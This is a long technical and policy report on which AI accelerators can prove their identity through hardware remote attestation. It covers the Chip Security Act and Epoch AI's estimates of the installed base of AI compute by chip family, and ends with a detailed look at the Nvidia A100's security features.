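# How Much of the World's Installed AI Compute Can Prove Its Identity in Hardware

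## What a chip needs in order to prove its identity

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip built to train or run AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Some accelerators have a secret key sealed in the silicon during manufacturing. The chip can use this key to sign a statement identifying itself and its firmware, the low-level code that operates the hardware, and someone in another location can check the signature. Engineers call this process remote attestation. Other accelerators have no such key, and a software update cannot add one.

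The share of the world's AI compute that can prove its identity matters because governments and researchers have proposed checking where chips already sold are, or what their owners use them for. Many of those proposals assume that chips can identify themselves. The installed base is all accelerators delivered and not yet retired. Since a new chip does the work of several old ones, a useful estimate measures computing power, in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, rather than the number of chips. The answer depends less on how many old chips are still in use than on what "prove its identity" means and how little some makers have published.

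### From the factory to the signed report

In a hypothetical example, a chip company called Alder designs an accelerator, number 4471, and sells it to a cloud company called Birch. A verifier, who might be one of Birch's customers or a government inspector, wants to confirm remotely that 4471 is a genuine Alder chip with unaltered firmware.

During manufacture, Alder burns a random secret into the chip's fuses, which are tiny switches that can be set only once. The secret yields a private key for signing messages and a matching public key that lets anyone check the signatures but not make them. The fuses are wired only to a small cryptographic block. Software can send that block a message and get a signature back, but no instruction reads the key out. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes this arrangement in the company's Blackwell GPUs, which never expose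 the private key to software, firmware or the host machine. The key and the circuits that protect it form the chip's hardware root of trust, on which every later check depends.

A key alone doesn't prove that a chip is genuine, since anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop in under a second. So before accelerator 4471 ships, Alder reads out its public key and signs a certificate, a short file stating that the key belongs to genuine Alder accelerator number 4471. Alder signs with a company private key and publishes the matching public key. A verifier who has Alder's public key can then tell the chip from a laptop, as long as Alder certifies only real chips.

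Two years later Birch switches the machine on. The first code to run sits in read-only memory in the chip, where neither Birch nor Alder can change it. Before this code starts the next piece of firmware, it computes that firmware's hash, a fingerprint of fixed length that comes out completely different if even one bit of the input changes. It then folds the fingerprint into a register that software cannot set at will:

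R_new = H( R_old ‖ H(firmware) )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Each piece of firmware measures the next in the same way before starting it. Because every value of R depends on all the earlier ones, malicious firmware that loads late cannot erase the record of its own loading. To do so, it would need an input that returns R to the approved value, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. This procedure, called measured boot, records the firmware that loads but does not block any of it.

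The verifier now sends 4471 a random number, perhaps 256 bits long, that it has never used before. Without this step Birch could save a good report on Monday, load altered firmware on Tuesday and replay Monday's report forever. The chip joins the number to the contents of the register and to its current settings, and signs the whole:

report = Sign( k, n ‖ R ‖ settings )

where k is the private key and n the verifier's number. (Many designs sign with a second key that the fused key vouches for. The logic is the same.)

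When the report arrives, the verifier checks that Alder signed the certificate and has not revoked it, that the report's signature matches the public key in the certificate, and that n is the number it just sent. Then it compares R with the reference values Alder publishes for approved firmware. NVIDIA calls its list of these values a reference integrity manifest. It also runs a remote service that makes the comparison and takes in measurements from the server's CPU at the same time.

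If everything matches, the check shows that a device holding 4471's key received the number and, unless someone has broken the hardware, started up with approved firmware. It does not show where 4471 is, who owns it or what model it is training. Establishing those facts requires additional mechanisms, which can be no more reliable than the identity check they depend on.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

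Words such as "secure" and "trusted" on a data sheet can refer to any of four things, and a chip may have one without the others.

Authenticated firmware, usually called Secure Boot, means that the chip runs only firmware that carries the maker's signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of how accelerators could support verifiable promises about AI development, pairs it with rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older version with known security holes. To enforce both, 4471 needs only Alder's *public* key, which is the same in every Alder chip and is not secret. So Alder could advertise excellent Secure Boot on a chip that can't prove anything to an outsider, because the chip can check Alder's signature but can't make a signature of its own. If an outsider asks for the chip's serial number over a network,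 any computer could have sent the reply.

(Secure boot has a physical weakness too. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which an attacker with the board on a bench disturbs the power supply at the exact moment of the signature check, so that unsigned firmware passes. Some chips have defenses against this, but an attacker who owns the data center has plenty of time to try.)

A device identity key is a private key unique to one chip. With the key and its certificate, the chip can prove its identity by signing a random number. If nothing measured the boot, the signature does not show what firmware was running. A maker may also fuse a unique secret into each chip only to encrypt local storage. Without a certificate for that secret, outsiders cannot use it to verify the chip's identity.

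Remote attestation is the full sequence above. Besides the key, it requires measured boot, a signed report, reference values and software to carry the messages. It does not hide data from the machine's operator, so Birch's engineers can attest 4471 and still read whatever their customer has loaded into its memory.

Confidential computing runs a workload in a trusted execution environment, which is protected by hardware so that the operator can neither read nor alter what runs inside. This requires extra circuits for isolation and encryption. It also depends on attestation, because customers need to check that the environment is real before sending it secret model weights. In NVIDIA's sequence, the machine receives the keys to decrypt a model only after its attestation evidence passes verification. This normally happens once, at startup.

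If a maker documents confidential computing for remote customers on a chip, the chip very probably has a certified identity key. This inference helps when documentation is thin, but it doesn't work in reverse, because a chip without documented confidential computing may still have a key.

### Why an update cannot supply a missing key

Suppose Birch also owns an older Alder chip, number 12, which has authenticated firmware but no secret of its own. Alder tries to fix this by sending an update that contains a private key. The file crosses Birch's network and sits on Birch's disks, so Birch can copy the key and install it on an ordinary server. That server can then answer every challenge as number 12, even if the real chip has been moved to another country or thrown away.

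Encrypting the update doesn't help, because Number 12 would need a key to decrypt it. Either that key is already hidden in the silicon, in which case the chip had a usable secret all along, or it arrives by the same route as the update and Birch copies it too.

A cleverer idea is to have the chip generate its own private key after the update and never send it anywhere. But a chip without protected storage can only keep the key in memory that the owner can read. Even with perfect storage, Alder would still have a problem with enrollment. When a public key arrives over the internet with a claim that it comes from number 12, Alder can't tell whether the chip or a laptop generated it, because a program can read and repeat any identifying information the chip has, including its serial number. This problem doesn't arise in the factory, where Alder has physical possession of the chip.

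The remaining options require physical work. Alder could recall old chips and enroll them in person, but only if the chips can store a key securely. Alternatively, someone could attach a separate security device with its own key. Petrie and Aarne consider several such retrofits, including a modified network card and a module in a spare server slot. Such a device proves only its own presence, and an attacker can separate it from the accelerator more easily than remove a circuit from inside the chip.

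Petrie and Aarne note that changes to the chip itself cannot reach accelerators that already exist. They guess that their proposed mechanism would take one to four years to get into all the leading designs. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that it would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to stop being useful for frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Their mechanism is far more ambitious than an identity key, but the second delay would apply to any new hardware.

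Firmware updates can change a lot about a chip that already has a key. Alder could send 4471 firmware that measures more of the boot process, closes a security hole, or answers a new kind of query. It could also switch on attestation in a chip that shipped without it, if the read-only code supports measurement and Alder recorded the chip's public key at the factory. Without that record, the enrollment problem comes back. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would stop the accelerator unless the maker or a regulator periodically renewed its authorization. All of these updates need the maker's help, because a chip with secure boot rejects everyone else's firmware.

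An estimate of the share therefore has to count chips that hold a dormant key, which might be able to attest next year, separately from chips with no key, which won't be able to, whatever their makers decide.

### Who can check

Now suppose Birch stops buying from Alder and designs its own accelerators, as several of the largest cloud companies do. Birch fuses the keys, signs the certificates and keeps the list of approved firmware. Every step works as before, and Birch can use the process to catch a tampered server or a counterfeit board that entered through a supplier.

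A certificate is only as believable as its issuer, and here the issuer is Birch, the party under inspection. An inspector who doubts Birch's word therefore learns nothing from the certificates. Birch could generate ten thousand key pairs on a laptop, certify each one as an accelerator, and have the laptop sign reports that pass verification.

Birch can let the inspector run the check himself. It would have to give him its root public key and its reference values, and let him send his own challenges to the machines. It would also have to give him some reason to think that only real chips received certificates, for instance by letting an auditor watch the keys being installed in the chips. Access could also be partial. A cloud customer might be able to verify the machine it rents while no regulator can verify the whole fleet.

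The difficulty is smaller when an outside company makes the chips, because Alder has its own reputation to protect and no obvious reason to lie for Birch. Alder also knows how many chips it certified, which helps because attestation can show that a chip is present but can't reveal chips that don't respond. But the verifier then has to trust Alder, and also the checking service if the maker runs it, as Nvidia does. A domestic regulator may accept this. For international agreements, Petrie and Aarne warn that there may be no single body that every party would trust with a deep view into its AI programs, so they want open-source, auditable hardware. The Chinese and American governments, for example, each have little reason to treat a certificate from the other country's companies as conclusive.

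For oversight, someone other than the chip's owner must be able to tell the real chip from a fake, using material the owner does not control. A chip can pass every technical test without meeting this requirement.

### The Chip Security Act

Interest in hardware identity comes largely from export controls. The United States restricts sales of powerful accelerators to China and some other countries, but smugglers get around the restrictions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that chips able to report their location reliably would let honest owners show cheaply that they still have the chips they bought, and might spare third countries from wider controls. It adds that verifiable reports of how much computing a developer has used for training could support regulation or a treaty.

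In the United States, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers chips in export classes 3A090 and 3A001.z, and computers in classes 4A090 and 4A003.z. The Senate version, S. 1705, lists the same classes. Broadly, these are the government's categories for high-performance AI chips and the machines that contain them. The bill applies to a chip based on its export class, regardless of whether it has an identity key.

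The Chip Security Act would not require such a key either. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows a "chip security mechanism" to use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, including periodic on-site audits. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require covered chips exported or transferred abroad to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. This requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. A separate rule, due by the same deadline, would require companies to report chips whose mechanism fails to confirm that they are where they should be. Stronger mechanisms could be required later, but Rehman, who opposes the slow timetable and claims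 no legal training, estimates that they might not become binding until about four years after passage. The May 2025 version had set a 180-day deadline for the first requirement. The amendment to the annual defense bill that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) would start the assessment of possible mechanisms on the day of enactment.

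One year is too short to design and ship new chips, so the first round of rules would have to rely either on keys that chips already carry or on people checking data centers in person against a list.

The technical option for locating a chip is a timed challenge, in which a server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. According to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, this gives the location to within a country. Light in optical fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, and the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer. This assumes that the reply came from the chip in question. Without a private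 key inside the chip, a cheap computer near the server can answer in its place while the chip runs in Shenzhen.

The committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page. By November the bill was one of three chip measures in the package of possible additions to the Senate's defense bill, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three. As of 4 December the final text was still to come, so the March wording may change.

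The industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replied that Nvidia itself had described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100 chips. It also complained that the trade associations want proof at global scale before any mandate but oppose the deployment that would provide it.

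Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist and a sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia is more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. The magazine published the interview on 12 November, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) both relay it.

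This is one interested party's memory of a conversation, which is weak evidence on its own, but other evidence partly supports it. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that Foster was right to say much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has since announced that cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence service. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that customers can use the service to prove the identity and location of their chips. The association may still have a point about scale, since a method that works on some H100s with a willing owner could fail across millions of chips, some of them held by smugglers. The phrase "Nvidia's chips" is also imprecise, because the bill can cover chips both with and without a fused key, and Foster's account does not distinguish between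 them.

Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require each advanced GPU to have a license to operate, verified before the chip could connect. The distinction would matter even more under that bill. A license can't be tied to an accelerator that has no secret of its own, so a license file issued for one chip would also work on a thousand others.

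## How the installed base is counted

Nobody has counted all the world's AI chips. Chipmakers report revenue but seldom unit sales, and cloud companies rarely say what they have bought. The closest substitute is AI Chip Sales, a dataset in which Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators each maker has sold, by model and quarter. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman), anyone can download the table, which Epoch AI updates daily. An estimate of how much compute can prove its identity depends on such a count, so errors in the count carry over to the estimate.

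### One Nvidia quarter

Nvidia reports the revenue of its data-center division each quarter and separates networking equipment from "compute", which is mostly GPUs and the servers around them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to get from there to a number of chips. The model takes off 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services, splits the remainder among chip models using executives' remarks on earnings calls, and divides by price:

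chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of sales ÷ average price

The quarter that ended in April 2025 is a convenient example because Nvidia disclosed unusually much about it. The company sold $4.6 billion worth of the H20, a heavily downgraded chip for the Chinese market, and Epoch AI puts this at about 13 percent of compute sales. Total compute revenue was therefore about $35 billion, with some $34.3 billion from hardware. Nvidia said that Blackwell, its newest generation at the time, made up nearly 70 percent, or $24 billion. That leaves about $5.7 billion for the H100 and H200, the main chips of the previous generation, Hopper. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, this gives:

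- Blackwell: $24.0 billion ÷ $37,200 ≈ 645,000 chips
- H100 and H200: $5.7 billion ÷ $25,600 ≈ 223,000 chips
- H20: $4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 404,000 chips

Price is the least certain input. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Most buyers get them in racks of 72, and estimates of the rack price run from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, part of which pays for networking. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range. At the low price, $24 billion corresponds to 727,000 chips, and at the high price, 571,000.

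### Why the unit matters

By number of chips, the H20 made up almost a third of that quarter's sales. But an H20 is much less powerful than a Blackwell, so Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides each chip's theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second, without credit for skipping zeros, by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion and its predecessor, the A100, 624 trillion, so an A100 counts as 0.32 H100e. A B200, the first widely sold Blackwell, can perform about 5,000 trillion and counts as 2.5.

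In these units the quarter comes to about 1.9 million H100e, of which Blackwell supplied 85 percent and the H20 only 3 percent.

The H100e ignores memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, and it ignores how well the software works. Epoch AI warns that an H100e from an AMD chip may be worth more or less than one from a Google chip, depending on the job, and considers the conversion most accurate for training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by a measure that includes memory and communication between chips, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The H100e is a reasonable unit for regulators who care about large training runs, but it probably understates how many AI agents the newest chips can run.

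### The makers that don't report sales

Google designs its own TPUs and until recently owned all of them, though it let cloud customers such as Anthropic use some. There are therefore no sales figures to work from, but Google pays Broadcom to turn its designs into finished chips, and Broadcom reports its revenue to shareholders. In 2025 Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI chips, roughly 65 percent of it from custom accelerators. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google.

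The price has to come from somewhere too, and neither company publishes it. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the parts and applies an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

For the TPU v6e, a part cost of around $1,750 and a margin between 50 and 65 percent imply a price between $3,500 and $5,000. Epoch AI estimates a price of $12,000 for the newer v7, while one research firm put it at $8,000. If the research firm is right, the same spending bought 50 percent more v7 chips than Epoch AI's price implies.

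The production mix may be an even bigger problem, since a v7 does about twelve times the work of a v5e and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate how many of each Broadcom made. When experts persuaded Epoch AI to revise its estimates in January 2026, the estimated number of TPUs rose 5 percent but their estimated compute rose 36 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

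Amazon's chips were harder for Epoch AI to count. In January it had no sales figure for Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip, so it estimated the total from data centers. Satellite images and company statements suggested that about a million were running at two large sites for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI then guessed what fraction of all Trainium2 chips those sites held and published a total of 2.5 million, noting in its January table that it was relatively confident the true number was above 2 million. In February Amazon announced "1.4 million chips landed", and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to match.

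There is less data on older Amazon chips. Different analysts' figures imply anywhere from 200,000 to a million of them in 2024, but each has about 30 percent of the computing power of a Trainium2, so even the high figure adds only 0.19 million H100e.

For Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, Epoch AI combines outside estimates, which differ widely for 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 653,000 of the newer Ascend 910C and 152,000 of the older 910B, the brokerage Bernstein counted 350,000 of each, and the U.S. Commerce Department gave 200,000 Ascend chips in total. Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis most, because its work is far more detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100e with a 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's figures would come to about 390,000 H100e and the Commerce Department's to at most about 155,000, both well below it.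 Huawei doesn't publish an 8-bit specification for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes its 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed.

AMD reports data-center revenue but combines its Instinct accelerators with ordinary server processors. It did disclose that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates the accelerators' share of data-center revenue at 25 to 53 percent, depending on the quarter.

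### The stock by family

The table sums Epoch AI's quarterly medians from the January 2026 version, with the March correction for Amazon. Epoch AI does not publish these family totals, so any errors in the addition are ours.

| Family | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) | 90% bounds, added up | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.5 | 6.4 | 5.5–7.5 | 37% |
| Nvidia Hopper, with H800 and H20 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 3.9–5.5 | 27% |
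| Google TPU | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.2–4.1 | 18% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9–1.2 | 6% |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7–1.4 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6–0.9 | 4% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2–0.4 | 2% |
| Total | 19.2 | 17.3 | | 100% |

The H100e column differs from its total by 0.1 because of rounding. Before the correction, Amazon's figure was 1.9 million H100e and the total was 18.1 million. Nvidia's figures end in late October 2025, Google's in early November and AMD's in September, while Amazon's and Huawei's run through the end of the year.

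Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval for most chip models in each quarter, usually a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median. The fourth column adds up the low ends and the high ends separately. Much of the error probably doesn't cancel across quarters, because a wrong guess about Broadcom's margin, for example, affects every quarter. If the errors were independent, some would cancel and the resulting range would overstate the uncertainty. The January table had no intervals for Amazon, so the range shown allows 10 percent either way on Trainium2, as Epoch AI suggests, plus the full spread for older chips.

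Counting in H100 equivalents (H100e) gives less weight to less powerful chips. A100s and A800s (the China version) make up 5 percent of the chips but 2 percent of the compute. Google's TPU v5e is a more extreme case, with 2.4 million chips that together supply less than half a million H100e.

### Checking the estimates against Nvidia's own numbers

In October 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, excluding China. He counted each Blackwell package as two GPUs because it holds two pieces of silicon, so the usual count would be 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

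The match between Epoch AI's Hopper count and Huang's figure is not an independent test of the count, because Epoch AI used that figure to set its price assumptions. When it fixed a bug in its Nvidia code in January, the Hopper count came out higher than Huang's figure allowed, so it raised the assumed prices slightly, and the count barely changed.

Blackwell is the better test, and the model's estimate for it is 15 percent below the disclosed number. Even if every quarter had come in at the high end of its 90 percent interval, the total would be 2.97 million, still slightly below that number. Epoch AI suggests that it may have set its Blackwell prices too high or assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. If Huang's figures are right, the stock contains about 0.9 million more H100e than the table shows, and Blackwell's share is 42 percent instead of 37.

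That error is tolerable here. The estimates of the relative size of Nvidia's generations are fairly reliable, and the estimate of Nvidia's total is more so, since it is based on audited revenue and prices that several sources report. Epoch AI has also begun a second check, described in its *AI chip components documentation*, which calculates how much memory and packaging its chip counts imply and compares the result with analysts' estimates of supply. The estimate for Google's chips can't be checked against a disclosure like Huang's, and those chips make up enough of the total for an error to matter.

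### Growth since the table

Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the H100e sold in each quarter from 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, computing capacity doubles every seven months. Epoch AI's October 2026 update found that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The 3.3 figure includes the 2023 boom, so 2.5 is the better guide to current growth.

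The growth rate also determines how old the stock is. If sales grow by a factor g each year, the share of all compute ever sold that is more than T years old is

1 ÷ g^T

Chips more than three years old supply about 6 percent of the total when g = 2.5 and 3 percent when g = 3.3.

The table is therefore well out of date. The third quarter of 2025 added about 3.7 million H100e to a stock of around 16 million. If additions then grew 2.5-fold a year, the next four quarters added another 27 million, and the total passed 40 million by the end of September 2026. Multiplying the 2025 stock by the 2.6 from *Data Insights* gives a similar total, though both growth rates come from the same sales data. On this projection, the A100s and A800s in the table now make up less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute.

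The 2026 evidence suggests that the mix of chips has changed less than the total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips and 2 million H100e, double the compute of the quarter before. That would be around a fifth of all additions, about the same share as a year earlier. Broadcom's revenue is consistent with a surge in TPUs. The investor site TIKR reports that Broadcom took in $16.7 billion from AI chips in one quarter. Custom accelerators brought in 73 percent of that, or $12.2 billion, nearly as much as they did in all of 2025. Some of those TPUs now go to Anthropic, so Google no longer owns them all. Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by the end of July, which suggests that most of what it added in the first half of 2026 was Blackwell.

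### What the count leaves out

The Nvidia data begin in early 2022, but the A100 went on sale in June 2020. As a guess to give a sense of scale, suppose that Nvidia sold as many A100s before the data start as after, about a million. The A100 line in the table would then double to 0.6 million H100e, just under 4 percent of the 2025 total. The data also omit Nvidia's data-center chips older than the A100.

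Epoch AI doesn't count lesser data-center GPUs such as the L40, but its model divides all of Nvidia's hardware revenue among the chips it does count, so L40 revenue inflates the number of H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023, which would add 65,000 to 98,000 H100s that don't exist. That is about 2 percent of the Hopper count, and the L40 and H100 may differ in their identity hardware. The count leaves out gaming GPUs entirely. People do use them for small AI jobs, but close to 90 percent of Nvidia's recent revenue comes from data centers.

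The table omits several makers. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Microsoft has disclosed little about its Maia chips, and Intel appears to have missed a modest sales target for its Gaudi line. Startups such as Cerebras and Groq are also missing. Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, a Chinese maker whose 135,000 chips through 2025 come to about 35,000 H100e. Epoch believes everything it still omits is probably less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute. It bases this estimate on fairly shallow research, and 10 percent would be more than the table lists for Amazon, AMD or Huawei.

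The total includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia got paid for them, but sales data can't show where they went. These are the chips that the Chip Security Act's sponsors most want to find. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Customs records suggest that some chips may have gone through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

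Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that owners have thrown away. It assumes that a chip lasts between three and six years, so most retirements must come from the oldest 6 percent or so of the stock. Chips that have been delivered but not installed may matter more. Epoch AI aims to count all the chips that makers have delivered, and a delivered chip can wait some time for a rack, a building or a power connection. Sales are growing so fast that one quarter's deliveries are about a fifth of everything ever sold. If the average chip took three months to install, the compute in operation would be about a fifth smaller than the total, and the missing part would be almost entirely the newest models.

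## Nvidia's A100 and older chips

Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, two years before the H100, and more than a million may still be running. It is the usual example of a chip that can't prove its identity and never will, and most of the evidence supports this view. Nvidia's documents suggest that the A100 can't sign reports with a key unique to each GPU, but in 2022 Microsoft described A100s that did.

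### What each generation added

In a 2023 post about the H100, Nvidia lists the security features of its data-center GPUs by generation. The V100 (Volta, 2017) uses AES, a standard encryption algorithm, to check its firmware for corruption or tampering. The next two generations, Turing (which includes the T4) and Ampere (which includes the A100), added encrypted firmware and firmware revocation, which lets Nvidia ban an old version after a vulnerability is found. They also added countermeasures against fault injection, the family of attacks that includes voltage glitching. According to the post, the on-die root of trust and attested boot arrived only with Hopper.

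An AES check requires a secret key, so a V100 must contain one. But Nvidia presumably ships the same firmware file for every V100 of a given model, in which case they all hold the same key and it can't be used to identify an individual chip. The features that Turing and Ampere added likewise control what the chip will run, but don't let it sign anything for an outsider.

The 2023 post implies that the A100 has no root of trust on its silicon die, while the product brief for the A100 80GB plug-in card (NVIDIA, 2022) describes a "primary root of trust within the GPU chip". The two mostly differ in terminology. The brief's root of trust provides secure boot, secure updates and rollback protection, but a table in the brief lists "No" for both firmware attestation and key revocation. Without key revocation, the GPU could not, on its own, block a stolen key that Nvidia uses to sign firmware.

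Some A100 cards have a second security chip, the CEC1712, on the circuit board beside the GPU. It checks the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU start, and it supplies the attestation and key revocation that the GPU lacks. After the CEC1712 ran short, NVIDIA offered the A100 80GB card and five less powerful Ampere cards both with and without it. NVIDIA said in its customer notice, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, that most customers would not need the extra protection. In the A100 guide from Lenovo Press, the only 80 GB card with its own part number is the version without the chip.

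Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, the DGX A100, has a CEC1712 on the tray that holds the GPUs, according to the firmware list in NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 23.12.1*. Nvidia hasn't published how many A100s it sold in each configuration, so the share of A100s with a board chip is unknown.

### Microsoft's confidential A100s

In 2022 Microsoft invited customers to a private preview of confidential virtual machines, each with up to four A100s. The machines relied on a feature called Ampere Protected Memory, which Nvidia created by writing new firmware for circuits that its GPUs already used to stop people from copying films.

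According to Microsoft's research group, the GPU starts in a confidential mode and sets aside a region of its memory that the host machine and other GPUs cannot read. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside a trusted execution environment on the CPU, requests an attestation report from the GPU and uses it to check that the GPU is genuine Nvidia hardware with approved firmware. The driver and SEC2, a security microcontroller on the GPU, then establish a session key. From then on they encrypt everything that passes between them, and SEC2 decrypts incoming data into the protected region.

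According to the same account, Nvidia gave the GPU's root of trust "a unique identity and a corresponding certificate created during manufacturing". SEC2 signed each report with a fresh key, and the GPU's unique device key certified that key. Microsoft Azure's announcement also describes attestation based on a unique identity that Nvidia installed at the factory. So the preview used a per-device key and, if these accounts are right, had everything remote attestation requires.

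The A100's confidential computing was incomplete. It kept a customer's data secret but not the customer's code, and it couldn't guarantee that nobody had altered either.

By March 2023, Microsoft was promoting the H100 and calling the A100 work "last year's preview" in *Unlocking the potential of Privacy-Preserving AI with Azure Confidential Computing* (antdl, 2023), a post on its site. A preview with H100s followed in November, according to Microsoft's *Preview* (2023), and later became a regular product. There is no sign that the A100 version ever did. When the H100 machines went on general sale, Nvidia described the H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing, which leaves out the A100. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a reply calls Ampere Protected Memory "more of a proof-of-concept" and says that attestation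 was at that time "effectively just Hopper". Intel, which runs an independent service for checking GPU reports, lists the H100 and the Blackwell B200 as supported and says that other generations may work but that it hasn't verified them.

### Where the key was

The preview could have worked even though the product was abandoned, but Microsoft's account is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's product brief. Nvidia added the table with "No" for attestation in March 2022, the year of the preview, so the discrepancy isn't due to an out-of-date document.

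Microsoft's "root of trust" may have been the CEC1712, a chip on the board. People in the industry often say "GPU" when they mean the whole board. The card maker PNY, for example, places the A100's root of trust "within the GPU" and two sentences later attributes it to the CEC1712. Nvidia also uses "root of trust" loosely. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* allows one to be inside or outside a device. If the A100's was outside the GPU, that would also explain why Nvidia stresses that Hopper's is *on-die*. The CEC1712 would then have held the certified identity and certified the key that SEC2 used to sign.

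The A100's silicon may instead have contained the identity key all along, and the brief may have described only the features Nvidia was selling. Microsoft's wording fits this explanation better, because its researchers wrote that confidential GPUs need a root of trust "on the GPU chip" and presented the A100 as a significant step toward that design.

The board chip seems somewhat more likely, because it fits Nvidia's documents without assuming that the company left out a feature it had already built. But neither company has published enough to settle the question.

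Where the key is stored matters for the claim that no update can give an A100 a hardware root of trust. An update can't add a secret to the silicon, for the reasons given earlier. But if the GPU already has a certified key, Nvidia could release attestation firmware that uses it, and the preview shows that such firmware once existed. If the key was in the board chip instead, the claim is correct for the GPU itself, and a card sold without a CEC1712 has no identity key. For now the A100 belongs among the chips that can't attest, with a note that some A100s may hold an unused key.

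### The location software

In December 2025, Reuters reported in an article carried by The Standard that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country a chip is in. Nvidia planned to release it first for Blackwell, which has more attestation features than Hopper or Ampere. An Nvidia official said the company was "examining options" for the two older generations.

Nothing public has followed for Ampere. The software became Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA now offers for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. NVIDIA's installation guide, *RPM Installation*, also limits attestation to Blackwell and newer chips. It lists Hopper as supported without attestation and doesn't mention Ampere.

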